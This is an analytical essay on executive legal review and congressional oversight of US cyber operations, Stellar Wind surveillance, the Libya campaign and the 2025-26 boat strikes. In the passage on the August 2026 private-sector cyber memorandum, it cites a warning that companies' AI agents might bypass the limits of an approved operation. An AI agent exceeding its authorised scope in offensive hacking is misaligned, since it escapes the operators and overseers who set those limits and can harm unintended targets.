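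Some operations also raise constitutional questions. Cyber Command might want to stop a foreign government from spreading propaganda by posing as Americans online, but Americans have a First Amendment right to receive information, even from abroad. Ney thought such an operation could be lawful, though few precedents addressed it directly. His lawyers would ask whether the operation targeted the foreign agents or the content of their message.

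The first test under international law is whether the operation amounts to a use of force. Pentagon lawyers ask whether it would cause injury or damage that would count as force if it came from a missile or a mine. Most operations fall well below that level. A second rule forbids a state from coercing another in its core functions, for instance by tampering with an election. Three years after Ney's speech, his successor, Caroline Krass, acknowledged in the Department of Defense's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* that the meaning of coercion was still "undertheorized and underdeveloped". Krass thought coercion had to include some acts short of force, since the rule would otherwise add nothing to the ban on force.

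Many other operations coerce nobody and break nothing physical but still enter a computer in another country without permission. A state that has suffered an unlawful act may sometimes respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be illegal. But Ney said the Pentagon often cannot establish in time both that a hostile act was unlawful and which state was behind it. The legality of these intrusions therefore depends heavily on whether violating another country's sovereignty is unlawful in itself.

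Ney answered that states' behaviour had not established a general ban on such intrusions. He pointed out that many governments had said nothing about countless publicly known intrusions into foreign networks. This argument is reasonable for the cases that became public but weaker as a guide to the law as a whole, because a government cannot protest against an operation it never discovers, and Krass conceded that outsiders rarely see what states do in cyberspace. Secrecy therefore helps to keep the law unsettled, and the Pentagon treats operations as permitted where the law is unsettled.

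Ney presented this as the view of his department. The State Department usually leads on international law, and under Directive 20 a disagreement between the two departments could have gone to the Justice Department. Directive 20 had also required third-country consent as a matter of policy, whatever the law on sovereignty required. When Trump revoked the directive, that requirement lapsed unless Memorandum 13 contains something similar.

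### Reports to Congress

Congress set reporting rules in sections 394 to 396 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. A president cannot cancel these rules with a new memorandum. The reports go to the defense committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both houses.

Section 394 requires the secretary of defense to brief the committees every quarter on military cyber operations, including secret ones. Section 395 requires written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. As of August 2025, the U.S. Code defined this as an operation by the armed forces against a foreign country or terrorist organisation, outside hostilities the United States had publicly acknowledged. The operation also had to carry a medium or high risk of at least one problem, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The secretary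 may add other cases. Covert actions are exempt, as are training exercises to which the affected countries have agreed.

Section 396 covers cyber tools intended as weapons. The military services review whether such tools are lawful under international law, and the secretary must send the committees the "aggregated results" of those reviews every quarter. The secretary must also report within 48 hours when the military uses an approved tool as a weapon.

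A committee therefore learns of a risky operation fairly quickly, though too late to object, and can ask about it. None of the three sections entitles it to the legal analysis of an operation, and aggregated results could show that the services rejected one weapon out of twenty but not what was wrong with it. Knowing that a weapon was approved also does little to establish whether a particular use of it was lawful. Since the Pentagon's own planners estimate the risks, an operation they wrongly rate as low-risk may appear only in the quarterly briefing.

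The intelligence committees are not on the list of recipients. *The Bloody Nose* (2019), a law journal article on section 395, describes a hypothetical case in which an intelligence committee's staff accuse an agency of breaking the law by not telling the committee about a military cyber operation. The agency's lawyer then has to work out whether an exception applies.

### Speed and dissent

Supporters of Memorandum 13 say the old process had stopped working. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, called it "frozen solid" in a memoir. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former top lawyer, told CyberScoop that sending individual decisions back to the NSC would undermine the purpose of delegation. In 2019 a White House cybersecurity official credited the new rules with "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*.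 Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, who led a congressional commission on cyber policy, wrote to Biden that the military had reportedly used its new powers "with great effect" against Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections.

These successes are hard to check because the operations are secret and the people vouching for them favoured the change. Evidence of harm is also limited, because an operation that angered an ally or exposed a spy would probably be classified too.

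Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, acknowledged to CyberScoop that decisions had sometimes been slow, but denied that they had been too slow. Christopher Painter, who had led the State Department's work on cyber issues, said the Pentagon had caused some of the delays itself. Both wanted other agencies involved because the Pentagon does not bear all the consequences of an operation. An attack on a server can strain relations with the country where the server is located, or reveal to an enemy that American spies already had access to it. Diplomats and intelligence officers are more likely to recognize those risks than the unit that wants to attack.

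Directive 20's text weakens the complaint about speed. It warned that offensive operations could take considerable time and effort to prepare if the necessary access and tools did not already exist, and other agencies could do much of their review during that preparation. But the directive's emergency route was narrow, and a foreign propaganda campaign shortly before an election would probably not have qualified. Access can also disappear when the target updates its software, so a long dispute between agencies can waste months of work.

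Delegation makes sense, then, for routine operations with small and predictable effects. Lin argued that most cyber operations are of this kind and that a new policy should specify which ones need the president's approval, including any that might affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons. Letting the Pentagon override the State Department without giving a reason is much harder to defend. Writing down the reason, as the 2022 agreement apparently required, should take little time and would give the White House a record to check.

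Legal review continued after delegation. Corn said the Pentagon checks every proposed operation for compliance with the law. But the lawyers who review an operation work for the department that wants to carry it out, as is now the case for many drone strikes.

### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that brings private companies into offensive cyber operations. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders the Justice and Homeland Security Departments to set up a programme against foreign criminal groups that defraud or hack Americans. Vetted American companies may propose operations and take part in them under contract. These companies may also make commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about threats, so a company could propose an attack on a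 group that has harmed its customers.

Each department appoints a director, and the directors must coordinate with each other and approve every operation in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) points out that the memorandum does not specify whether anyone else may approve such an operation.

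If an operation targets an American or otherwise affects the government's duties under the Constitution, federal law or international law, the Justice Department's review must ensure that it has any authorisation it needs, including from a court. This condition could cover almost every intrusion into a foreign computer, or very few if the department's lawyers share Ney's view of sovereignty. The department also helps to run the programme it reviews.

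Other agencies regain a role, though perhaps a small one. The procedures must provide for "deconfliction" with the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, which means checking that one agency's operation does not disrupt another's. Cooper and Chertoff compare this to Directive 20. But the published text gives none of these agencies a veto, and the details depend on a classified annex, as Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) also notes. Under the memorandum, officials must also assume that a group does not belong to a foreign government unless "clear intelligence" shows that it does. Governments often use criminal hackers as proxies and hide the connection, so this rule could lead an American company to attack a group that works for a foreign state.

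The memorandum is also unclear about who will carry out the operations. In one passage, the directors approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". Other passages authorise the companies to conduct operations and require them to stop if they hit an American system by mistake. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), federal law enforcement uses the cyber tools and companies "help conduct" the operations. Together, these passages suggest that company employees will do at least some of the hacking.

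The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the activity of a law enforcement agency, but no court has directly ruled on whether that exemption protects a private company working for one. A company that goes beyond its orders may also lose the immunity that contractors can claim for acts the government directed. Cooper and Chertoff warn that the same could happen to a company whose AI agents bypass the limits of an approved operation.

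Companies must report on their operations to the centre that runs the programme. The directors must report on the programme's status within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, and every year after that, but only to two White House officials. The memorandum does not provide for a report to Congress. Sections 394 to 396 would not require one either, since they cover the military and not the Justice or Homeland Security Departments.

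Much depends on the operating procedures, which the directors had to establish within 60 days, by 11 October 2026. Shortly after the signing, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warned that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". It is unclear whether the directors met the deadline. The memorandum does not require them to publish the procedures, parts of which must follow the classified annex.

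## Warrantless surveillance after 2001

Congress created a court to approve surveillance of communications inside the United States, which it has not done for drone strikes or hacking. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a judge's order for such surveillance and makes it a crime for officials to conduct it without statutory authority. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court, in a programme the NSA called Stellar Wind. For nineteen months, a single OLC lawyer wrote the legal opinions supporting the programme.

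In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the agencies involved, to investigate. The inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Their longer classified report (2009) was released with redactions in 2015, after the New York Times sued for it. It included the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Several central figures, including the lawyer who wrote the opinions, refused to be interviewed, so the account relies heavily on the lawyers who later objected to those opinions.

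### One lawyer's opinion

Stellar Wind collected the contents of phone calls and emails, and metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. David Addington, counsel to Vice President Cheney, drafted the first authorisation. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, gave technical advice, but the agency's general counsel had no part in the drafting. The text allowed the NSA to intercept calls wholly within the United States. Hayden did not realise this until Addington mentioned it, and he replied that the NSA would not intercept such calls. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the document's "form and legality" on the day he first learned of the programme.

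John Yoo, a deputy at OLC, finished the first opinion on the actual programme on 2 November, four weeks after the programme began. He acknowledged that the opinion had not gone through the office's usual editing and review. Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the president's constitutional power to gather intelligence against an attacker. He therefore treated FISA as only a "safe harbor", a procedure the president could use but did not have to. Yoo also found the surveillance reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, because the government's interest in national security outweighed individual privacy.

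The opinion left out a provision of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. Yoo also did not discuss the Supreme Court's 1952 steel mills decision, a leading case on a president's power to act against the wishes of Congress. He described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover everything the agency was doing.

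Bush had to renew the authorisation every 30 to 60 days, which should have given lawyers regular chances to reconsider it. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts assessed the terrorist threat in writing, and OLC checked whether the assessment justified continuing. The CIA analysts who wrote the early assessments did not know their purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, that recommended the surveillance. When the CIA's top lawyer thought a draft unconvincing, he asked for more information about the threat. No director refused to sign. At each renewal, officials therefore reviewed the terrorist threat but did not re-examine Yoo's reading of FISA.

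### Who could not read it

According to Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could know about it. Until May 2003, the only three people in the Justice Department outside the FBI who knew were Ashcroft, Yoo and James Baker, whose office handled applications to the surveillance court. Baker gained access only after noticing "strange, unattributed" language that pointed to the programme.

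Jay Bybee, who headed OLC and supervised Yoo, never learned of the surveillance program while he was there. OLC custom required a second deputy to check Yoo's drafts, but none could. Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access to the program, but it did not.

The NSA's lawyers knew how the programme worked but were not allowed to read the opinions. When Robert Deitz, the agency's general counsel, asked for a copy, Addington refused and read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure telephone. Deitz still advised Hayden that the programme was lawful. Another senior NSA lawyer said he had felt no need to read the opinions, because his main concern was whether "Justice was comfortable with it". The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the programme until August 2002, and when he later asked for the opinions, Addington angrily refused.

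The NSA's lawyers deferred to the Justice Department's sign-off, which depended on a lawyer who had misunderstood what the NSA was doing. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, thought the NSA's lawyers might have found mistakes early if they had seen the office's opinions.

A few outsiders knew of the programme but could not test the legal reasoning behind it. The surveillance court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, heard about it in January 2002, when Ashcroft made clear that nobody was asking the court to approve it. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, could read a letter from Yoo while at the White House but could not keep it. Officials gave 17 briefings to members of Congress and their staff before the press revealed it in December 2005. Hayden said that nobody at any briefing had suggested stopping the programme.

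### New lawyers

The White House wanted Yoo to succeed Bybee in 2003, but Ashcroft blocked the appointment and Yoo left that May. Patrick Philbin, another OLC deputy, took over the work. Addington told him to review the threat assessments and advise Ashcroft on whether to sign the renewals. Philbin, who had practised telecommunications law, also read the old opinions and visited the NSA three times that summer. He noticed the missing wartime provision and then factual errors in a summary by Yoo, and came to think "the whole legal analysis was screwed up". In August he told Ashcroft that the reasoning was defective but the conclusions were probably right, and advised him to keep signing while he drafted a new opinion.

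Addington made Philbin justify the request to let Goldsmith into Stellar Wind, and told him he would be "fine" with keeping Goldsmith out. By December 2003 Philbin and Goldsmith were warning the White House that the programme might not be able to continue in its existing form. Addington and Gonzales replied that they would "pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. They still resisted letting in James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, who did not learn of the programme until 17 February 2004.

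By then the lawyers were applying an easier test. Comey told DOJ OIG that OLC looks for the best view of the law when the government is only planning something, but for a programme already under way it asks whether reasonable legal arguments can support continuing. Goldsmith said OLC almost never reviewed programmes already under way, because the pressure "to say 'yes' to the President" would lower its standards. Even under the easier test, he and Philbin could not find a legal basis for part of Stellar Wind. The redacted reports do not identify that part, but according to The Week's *How the NSA won its war*, Comey objected to the bulk collection of internet data.

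### The refusal in March 2004

The authorisation in force was due to expire on 11 March. A week earlier, Comey explained the problems to Ashcroft, who told him to have them fixed. A few hours later Ashcroft was in hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey took over his powers.

On 5 March Gonzales asked OLC for a letter stating that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". The request led Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin to reread the opinions, and they concluded that the opinions did not describe some of the NSA's activities and so could not support them. The next day Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that certain activities should stop.

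Gonzales proposed a thirty-day extension to give Ashcroft time to recover, but Goldsmith refused to recommend it. Cheney warned Comey that his refusal would put "thousands" of lives at risk. At a meeting without Comey, Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the programme without the department's approval. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, answered, "I could have a problem with that." The inspectors general later reported that Hayden considered the programme extremely valuable, but the Justice Department's inspector general found that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

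On 10 March White House officials briefed eight congressional leaders without anyone from the Justice Department present. Gonzales recalled that the leaders agreed the program should continue, but three of them later denied this. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room for him to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey, Ashcroft explained his legal objections, then said they did not matter because Comey was now the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes. Mueller arrived moments later and described Ashcroft in his notes as "feeble, barely articulate".

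The next morning Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. The new text stated explicitly that the president's power as commander in chief overrode FISA. Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation. Mueller wrote one by hand at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, saying he would have to resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Mueller each spoke privately with Bush later that morning. Comey had the impression that Bush's staff had not fully informed the president of the department's concerns.

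The lawyers did not try to shut the programme down themselves. Comey let the FBI keep cooperating after Goldsmith advised him that the president's decision about the law bound the whole executive branch. On 16 March Comey wrote to Gonzales that some activities still had no legal basis and should end at once. Gonzales answered that Bush had "addressed definitively for the Executive Branch" what the law meant. The next day Bush decided to change the programme.

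### What changed

On 19 March Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped a week later, according to a draft by its inspector general quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013). The interruption lasted less than four months, as Kollar-Kotelly approved bulk collection under FISA on 14 July, accepting a novel use of a provision on devices that record the numbers and addresses people contact. The collection of phone records moved to court orders in 2006, and the interception of contents followed in 2007. Internet metadata collection ended in 2011, according to an official statement reproduced by The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records.

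Goldsmith and Philbin completed their replacement opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004), on 6 May. They relied mainly on the 2001 authorisation of force against al-Qaeda, the statute that would later support the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki. They argued that it allowed the military to intercept the enemy's communications despite FISA. As a fallback, they argued, much as Yoo had, that FISA would be unconstitutional if it stopped the president from defending the country in wartime. Warrantless interception of international calls therefore continued for almost three more years.

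The blog emptywheel goes further, arguing that Goldsmith authorised bulk internet collection instead of shutting it down. This account omits the interruption in collection, but the lawyers did change the programme's legal basis more than its scope.

Moving the surveillance to court orders added a reviewer who could impose conditions. Kollar-Kotelly required the NSA to log searches of the internet data. The court later learned that the agency had been checking phone records against numbers that did not meet the required standard. In March 2009, it barred the NSA from searching those records without case-by-case permission, except in emergencies. The court depended on the government to report the violation, but it could then restrict the NSA without White House approval.

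None of this was public at the time. The first press reports came 21 months after the hospital visit, and the dispute became widely known only when Comey testified to the Senate in May 2007. The inspectors general reported in 2009 that the Justice Department's own inspector general considered it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to have relied on one lawyer. The department's ethics office was also reviewing whether the early opinions had breached professional standards. The department declined to comment on that review when the blog emptywheel asked in April 2010.

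### The value of a signature

No law required the attorney general to certify the programme. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the attorney general's signature reassured the NSA and the private companies helping it. He added that the signature would also be useful for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general later investigated.

The signature mattered because the people running Stellar Wind risked prosecution. A previously redacted page in DOJ OIG (2016) shows that Yoo had considered FISA's civil and criminal penalties and argued that applying them would infringe the president's powers. An NSA employee charged with breaking the law could have argued that the Justice Department had approved the work, a defence known as entrapment by estoppel. That defence would have been weak if the department had approved a different activity, which helps explain why Gonzales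 wanted a letter saying that the old opinions covered the programme. It may also explain why the renewal of 11 March stated that the attorney general had already approved the same activities. Ashcroft called that statement "inappropriate" and later wrote that he had signed earlier renewals under a misimpression. Later authorisations omitted the statement.

The need for this protection gave the Justice Department leverage. Mueller told Bush that a presidential order alone could not assure that the FBI's work was legal. Comey's refusal to sign left everyone who continued the programme with a weaker defence if a later administration investigated.

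OLC's opinions on interrogation gave officials similar protection. In August 2002 Bybee signed opinions, drafted by Yoo, advising the CIA that it could lawfully use waterboarding and other brutal methods. Goldsmith withdrew the main opinion in June 2004. Officials could no longer safely rely on its reasoning, but those who had already done so in good faith were still protected. Attorney General Eric Holder later confirmed this when he decided not to prosecute them.

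The interrogation opinions also show that adding lawyers is not enough. DOJ OIG found that at least three OLC lawyers, including Bybee and Philbin, had worked with Yoo on that analysis or supervised it. Yoo had also regularly consulted lawyers in the department's Criminal Division and at other agencies. Additional readers make it more likely that someone will notice an omitted statute or a wrong description of the facts, but they help less when they share the author's view of presidential power or feel the same pressure to approve.

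### Professional duty or luck

Those who trust internal review see March 2004 as proof that executive lawyers can stop a president. The vice president had told the lawyers that thousands of people might die, and no court or committee was backing them, but Bush gave way within a week of renewing the programme over their objections. The lawyers served in his administration, and Yoo himself had recommended Goldsmith for the job, which suggests that they acted from professional duty rather than political opposition. Other lawyers in their place might have felt the same duty.

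Sceptics can point to how much depended on individuals. If Ashcroft had let Yoo take over OLC, the author of the opinions would have been in charge of reviewing them. Philbin could have checked the threat assessments and gone no further. Goldsmith told DOJ OIG that "ninety-nine out of a hundred" lawyers in Philbin's position would have relied on the existing opinions. Addington could also have kept Goldsmith out, as he had others.

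The sceptics explain the delay better. The errors were plain enough for Philbin to find by reading the statute and visiting the NSA. OLC's usual second review might have caught them in 2001, but the White House was able to suspend it because it was only a custom. However, Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller all prepared to resign once they understood the problem, which chance does not explain. Their professional standards had some effect, but only after the White House had let them see the programme.

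A president would have a stronger formal position in such a dispute today. Gonzales claimed that Bush had settled the law for the executive branch, but he had only a letter to support this. Executive Order 14215 would now support the same claim. An attorney general could still refuse to sign and then resign, as Comey was prepared to do.

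## Libya in 2011 and the boat strikes since 2025

The lawyers who objected to Stellar Wind had leverage because the FBI would not accept the president's approval without the Justice Department's. An objection matters less when another senior lawyer is willing to approve the same operation. President Obama had such lawyers in 2011, when he wanted to continue the air war in Libya without asking Congress, and so did President Trump in 2025, when he wanted the military to destroy boats suspected of carrying drugs. Both administrations also relied on a narrow reading of the word "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution.

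### The sixty-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam. It requires a president who sends American forces into "hostilities" without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. Under section 5(b), the president then has 60 days to get Congress's approval or end the operation, with up to 30 more days if the forces need them to withdraw safely.

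The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". If an operation falls short of hostilities, the sixty days never begin, so executive lawyers can avoid the deadline by reading the word narrowly. Because judges have dismissed legislators' suits over the resolution, the executive branch in practice decides what the word means.

### Obama's choice on Libya

American and allied forces began attacking Muammar Gaddafi's army in March 2011, as it threatened the city of Benghazi. According to *Liveblogging Session 7*, the legal site Lawfare's summary of a talk by New York Times reporter Charlie Savage, Obama started the operation without Congress because a massacre seemed imminent, the United Nations supported intervention, and his administration thought the operation did not amount to "war" in the constitutional sense.

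None of this extended the sixty days, which ended on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command and American forces were mostly refuelling allied aircraft and gathering intelligence for them, but American drones were still firing missiles.

Savage (2011) reported in *2 Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate* that Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, thought this still amounted to hostilities. Jack Goldsmith, who had led OLC during the fight over Stellar Wind, wrote in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011) that on Johnson and Krass's reading, section 5(b) required Obama to end the mission or scale it back. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the operation fell short of hostilities, and Obama adopted their view. Savage's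 account of the split came from officials he did not name.

Koh defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that June. He argued that four limits together kept the campaign below the level of hostilities: the mission was narrow, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest. He also had a precedent from 1975, when the State Department and the Pentagon told Congress that hostilities meant active exchanges of fire between American and opposing units. Libyan soldiers could not fire back at drone operators.

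Koh thought the War Powers Resolution was mainly meant to keep American troops out of another Vietnam. His critics thought it also protected Congress's right to decide whether the country fights at all, and that a missile strike is fighting even if the target can't shoot back. Their view better fits the ordinary meaning of "hostilities". An awkward consequence of Koh's view is that Congress has to approve less of the fighting as a president gives more of it to machines.

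According to Savage's later talk, Johnson and Krass thought the United States would no longer be in hostilities if it stopped firing missiles. Obama could therefore have lawfully stayed in the campaign and kept helping the allies with American tankers and surveillance aircraft, but he turned that option down.

The White House never asked OLC for a formal, binding opinion. It collected Krass's view along with those of the other lawyers, and Obama chose among them. He had the power to do that, and the law was unsettled enough for both sides to argue in good faith. But when OLC is only one adviser among several, a president can look for a lawyer who will give him the answer he wants.

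Even so, the dissenters' analysis reached the president, and he kept both of them in government. Krass later became the Pentagon's general counsel. Koh had to defend the winning argument at a public Senate hearing within weeks, but the senators heard only his side. According to emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar's-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, the committee's chairman, John Kerry, acknowledged that it had invited the overruled lawyers, who declined. That month the House of Representatives refused either to authorise the campaign or to cut off money for it.

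### The campaign against the boats

On 30 November 2026 the US military killed six people in a strike on a boat in the Caribbean. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counted it as the 73rd boat strike the government had disclosed. Another strike on 5 December brought the deaths since September 2025 to at least 248, according to the Associated Press count in the Jamaica Gleaner's *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), though UPI had counted 249 before that strike. Southern Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that "confirmed intelligence" tied the latest boat to drug trafficking, but offered no evidence that it was carrying drugs.

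Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over OLC's legal opinion, describes how the campaign began. On 25 July 2025 Trump authorised the military to use force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the strikes, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on a boat before attacking it. The 2013 rules for drone strikes, by contrast, required most targets to be reviewed by name. The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people, and OLC issued its opinion three days later.

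Nobody involved in the first strike could have read the opinion, although press reports had dated it to the summer, before the strikes began. Lawyers may well have given their advice orally by then. An unnamed administration official told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the Daily Herald, that the opinion "memorialized a decision" a group of lawyers had made.

The legal case starts with Trump's determination that the "cumulative effects" of the groups' hostile acts had put the United States in an armed conflict with them, according to the administration's notice to Congress, quoted by Lawfare. The Pentagon called the smugglers "unlawful combatants" in a memo to legislators, according to a CNN article on the website of KVIA, a Texas television station. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Outside one, smugglers are criminal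 suspects, and officers may kill them only to stop an immediate threat to life.

OLC's opinion reportedly also treats the drugs themselves as the military target, because selling them pays for the cartels' side of the war, two unnamed sources told The Intercept (2025). Under this theory, the crew need not be fighters. Their deaths would count as incidental harm, which the law of war allows if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawyer would then have to weigh the crew's lives against the military advantage of destroying one cargo of cocaine.

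Critics deny that there is a war. An unnamed person familiar with the internal debate told the Post that no organised armed groups were trying to kill Americans. An article in Just Security argues that without a war the killings cannot even be war crimes. The administration has told the United Nations that it is acting in self-defence. Force in self-defence must be necessary to stop an attack, but the commander of Southern Command has publicly acknowledged that the strikes cannot stem drug trafficking in America, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Fentanyl, the main cause of American overdose deaths, usually arrives overland from Mexico.

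### "Hostilities" again

Trump notified Congress of the first strike on 4 September 2025, so the sixty days ended in early November. Around that time the Washington Post reported that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had told members of Congress that the limit did not apply. The argument was that there were no hostilities, because the drones flew mostly from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger American personnel.

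Gaiser makes an argument similar to Koh's but drops most of the limits Koh relied on. The Libya campaign had a defined mission with United Nations support, and it ended within eight months. The boat strikes have gone on for fifteen months with no stated end. Koh insisted that his four limits worked in combination. If the safety of American personnel is enough by itself, a president could bomb almost any weak opponent indefinitely without asking Congress.

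The argument also fits badly with the administration's claim that it may kill the crews because they are at war with Americans. An armed conflict with a non-state group normally requires sustained violence between organised forces, but the administration argues that the sixty-day limit does not apply because the boats cannot hurt Americans. Lawyers can reconcile the two positions, since each law has its own test. But nobody on the boats is shooting back, which is the fact that helps the administration most under the War Powers Resolution and also the best evidence that there is no armed conflict.

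Congress could have settled the matter itself. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes.

### Objections inside the agencies

Almost everything known about the lawyers' objections comes from anonymous officials. They told the Post that the White House first wanted the CIA to kill traffickers and began drafting a covert-action finding in the first half of 2025. Lawyers at the CIA and elsewhere asked whether American law allowed the government to kill traffickers who were not seeking to attack Americans and whose identities it might not know. After the lawyers objected, the White House went ahead with a plan to use the military.

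Paul Ney was among those who had raised concerns, three former officials told the Post. He had given the 2020 speech on reviewing cyber operations as the Pentagon's general counsel, and was the NSC's legal adviser in 2025. The White House let him go that May, but a senior administration official said this was because dividing legal work between the NSC and the White House counsel's office had never worked.

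In September 2025 the CIA's director also replaced a career lawyer who had reportedly questioned the use of lethal force, making his own deputy, Michael Ellis, the acting general counsel. Ellis then supported the finding, according to two people familiar with the matter, and Trump signed it in October. An agency spokeswoman said the director had chosen Ellis for his reputation as a national security lawyer. The CIA is not known to have carried out any of the boat strikes, though it supplies intelligence for them. Still, for about two months Ellis was both the agency's chief lawyer and its second most senior official.

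Political appointees at the Pentagon largely kept career civilian lawyers out of the discussions until November, the Post's sources said. Raw Story's *Trump Pentagon's own lawyers raise alarms about alleged drug boat bombings* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some defence officials and career military lawyers had put their concerns in writing. Junior officers who feared prosecution reportedly asked judge advocates for written approval before taking part in strikes, but apparently did not get it.

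The Pentagon denied on the record that any of its lawyers "with knowledge of these operations" had raised concerns with lawyers in the chain of command about the strikes carried out so far. That denial does not cover lawyers whom officials had kept out of the operations, objections to the plan before September, or complaints to anyone who was not a lawyer, so both accounts could be largely true.

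### A restricted lawyers' group

Some group of agency lawyers did review the strikes. In October 2025 Charles Young, the nominee for Army general counsel, told senators that lawyers from across the national security agencies had contributed to OLC's opinion on the strikes. At another hearing that day, Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to confirm that the opinion existed, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* (2025).

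The only description of the group's membership comes from the unnamed administration official who spoke to the Post. The official called it a "restricted interagency lawyers group" of four political appointees and four career lawyers, two of them in uniform. The group unanimously concluded that the strikes were a legal option for the president.

If that is accurate, the interagency review took place, and the military had a voice in it. But unanimity is weak evidence because several of the lawyers known to have had doubts had already left or lost their part in the discussions, and the official did not explain who had picked the eight. The NSC's legal staff, which usually convenes such reviews, was also gone. In 2011 the president had to choose between two written positions on Libya, but for the boat strikes the president apparently received only one.

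A Just Security article by two former government lawyers on the collapse of legal oversight traces the interagency group to the Kennedy administration. Because so many experts think the strikes are illegal, the article concludes that the channels of review "are no longer functioning as intended". That inference is too quick, since the review of Libya worked much as intended and still ended in a doubtful reading of the law. The changes in who took part in the review are better evidence that it has stopped working as intended.

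It is unclear whether the older group still meets regularly. Young's testimony and the official's description both concern a single operation. The NSC had a legal adviser again by December 2025, when OLC addressed its opinion on the Maduro raid to that adviser. The administration has said that the White House counsel's office now handles NSC legal work. The White House may now call meetings of the group only when it wants them and choose which lawyers to invite.

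### Judge advocates and the second strike

In February 2025 Hegseth also announced that he was replacing the top judge advocates, or uniformed lawyers, of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said they were not well suited to the job and that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That September he approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, which could leave fewer to advise commanders.

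Soon after the first boat strike, a former judge advocate who taught at West Point replied in Lawfare that military lawyers are a safeguard against the criminal use of force. He argued that the attack raised serious questions about whether lawyers who should have objected were available and effective. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, expressed concern that judge advocates had approved the attack, and greater concern that commanders might have excluded them from the decision.

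Lawyers were present during the boat strike of 2 September 2025. After the first missile hit, two survivors climbed onto the overturned hull and waved their arms, according to six people who saw the video and spoke to The Intercept (2025). The two men drifted for about 45 minutes while Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, sought guidance from his top legal adviser, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi. The military then struck again and killed both men.

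The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The White House said Bradley had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed.

Fox News reported that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, told reporters after a briefing from Bradley that a judge advocate had been in the command centre and that dozens of lawyers had watched the operation. Cotton meant this as reassurance, but if dozens of lawyers watched two men on a wreck for three-quarters of an hour and the second strike still went ahead, having that many lawyers watch was not much of a safeguard.

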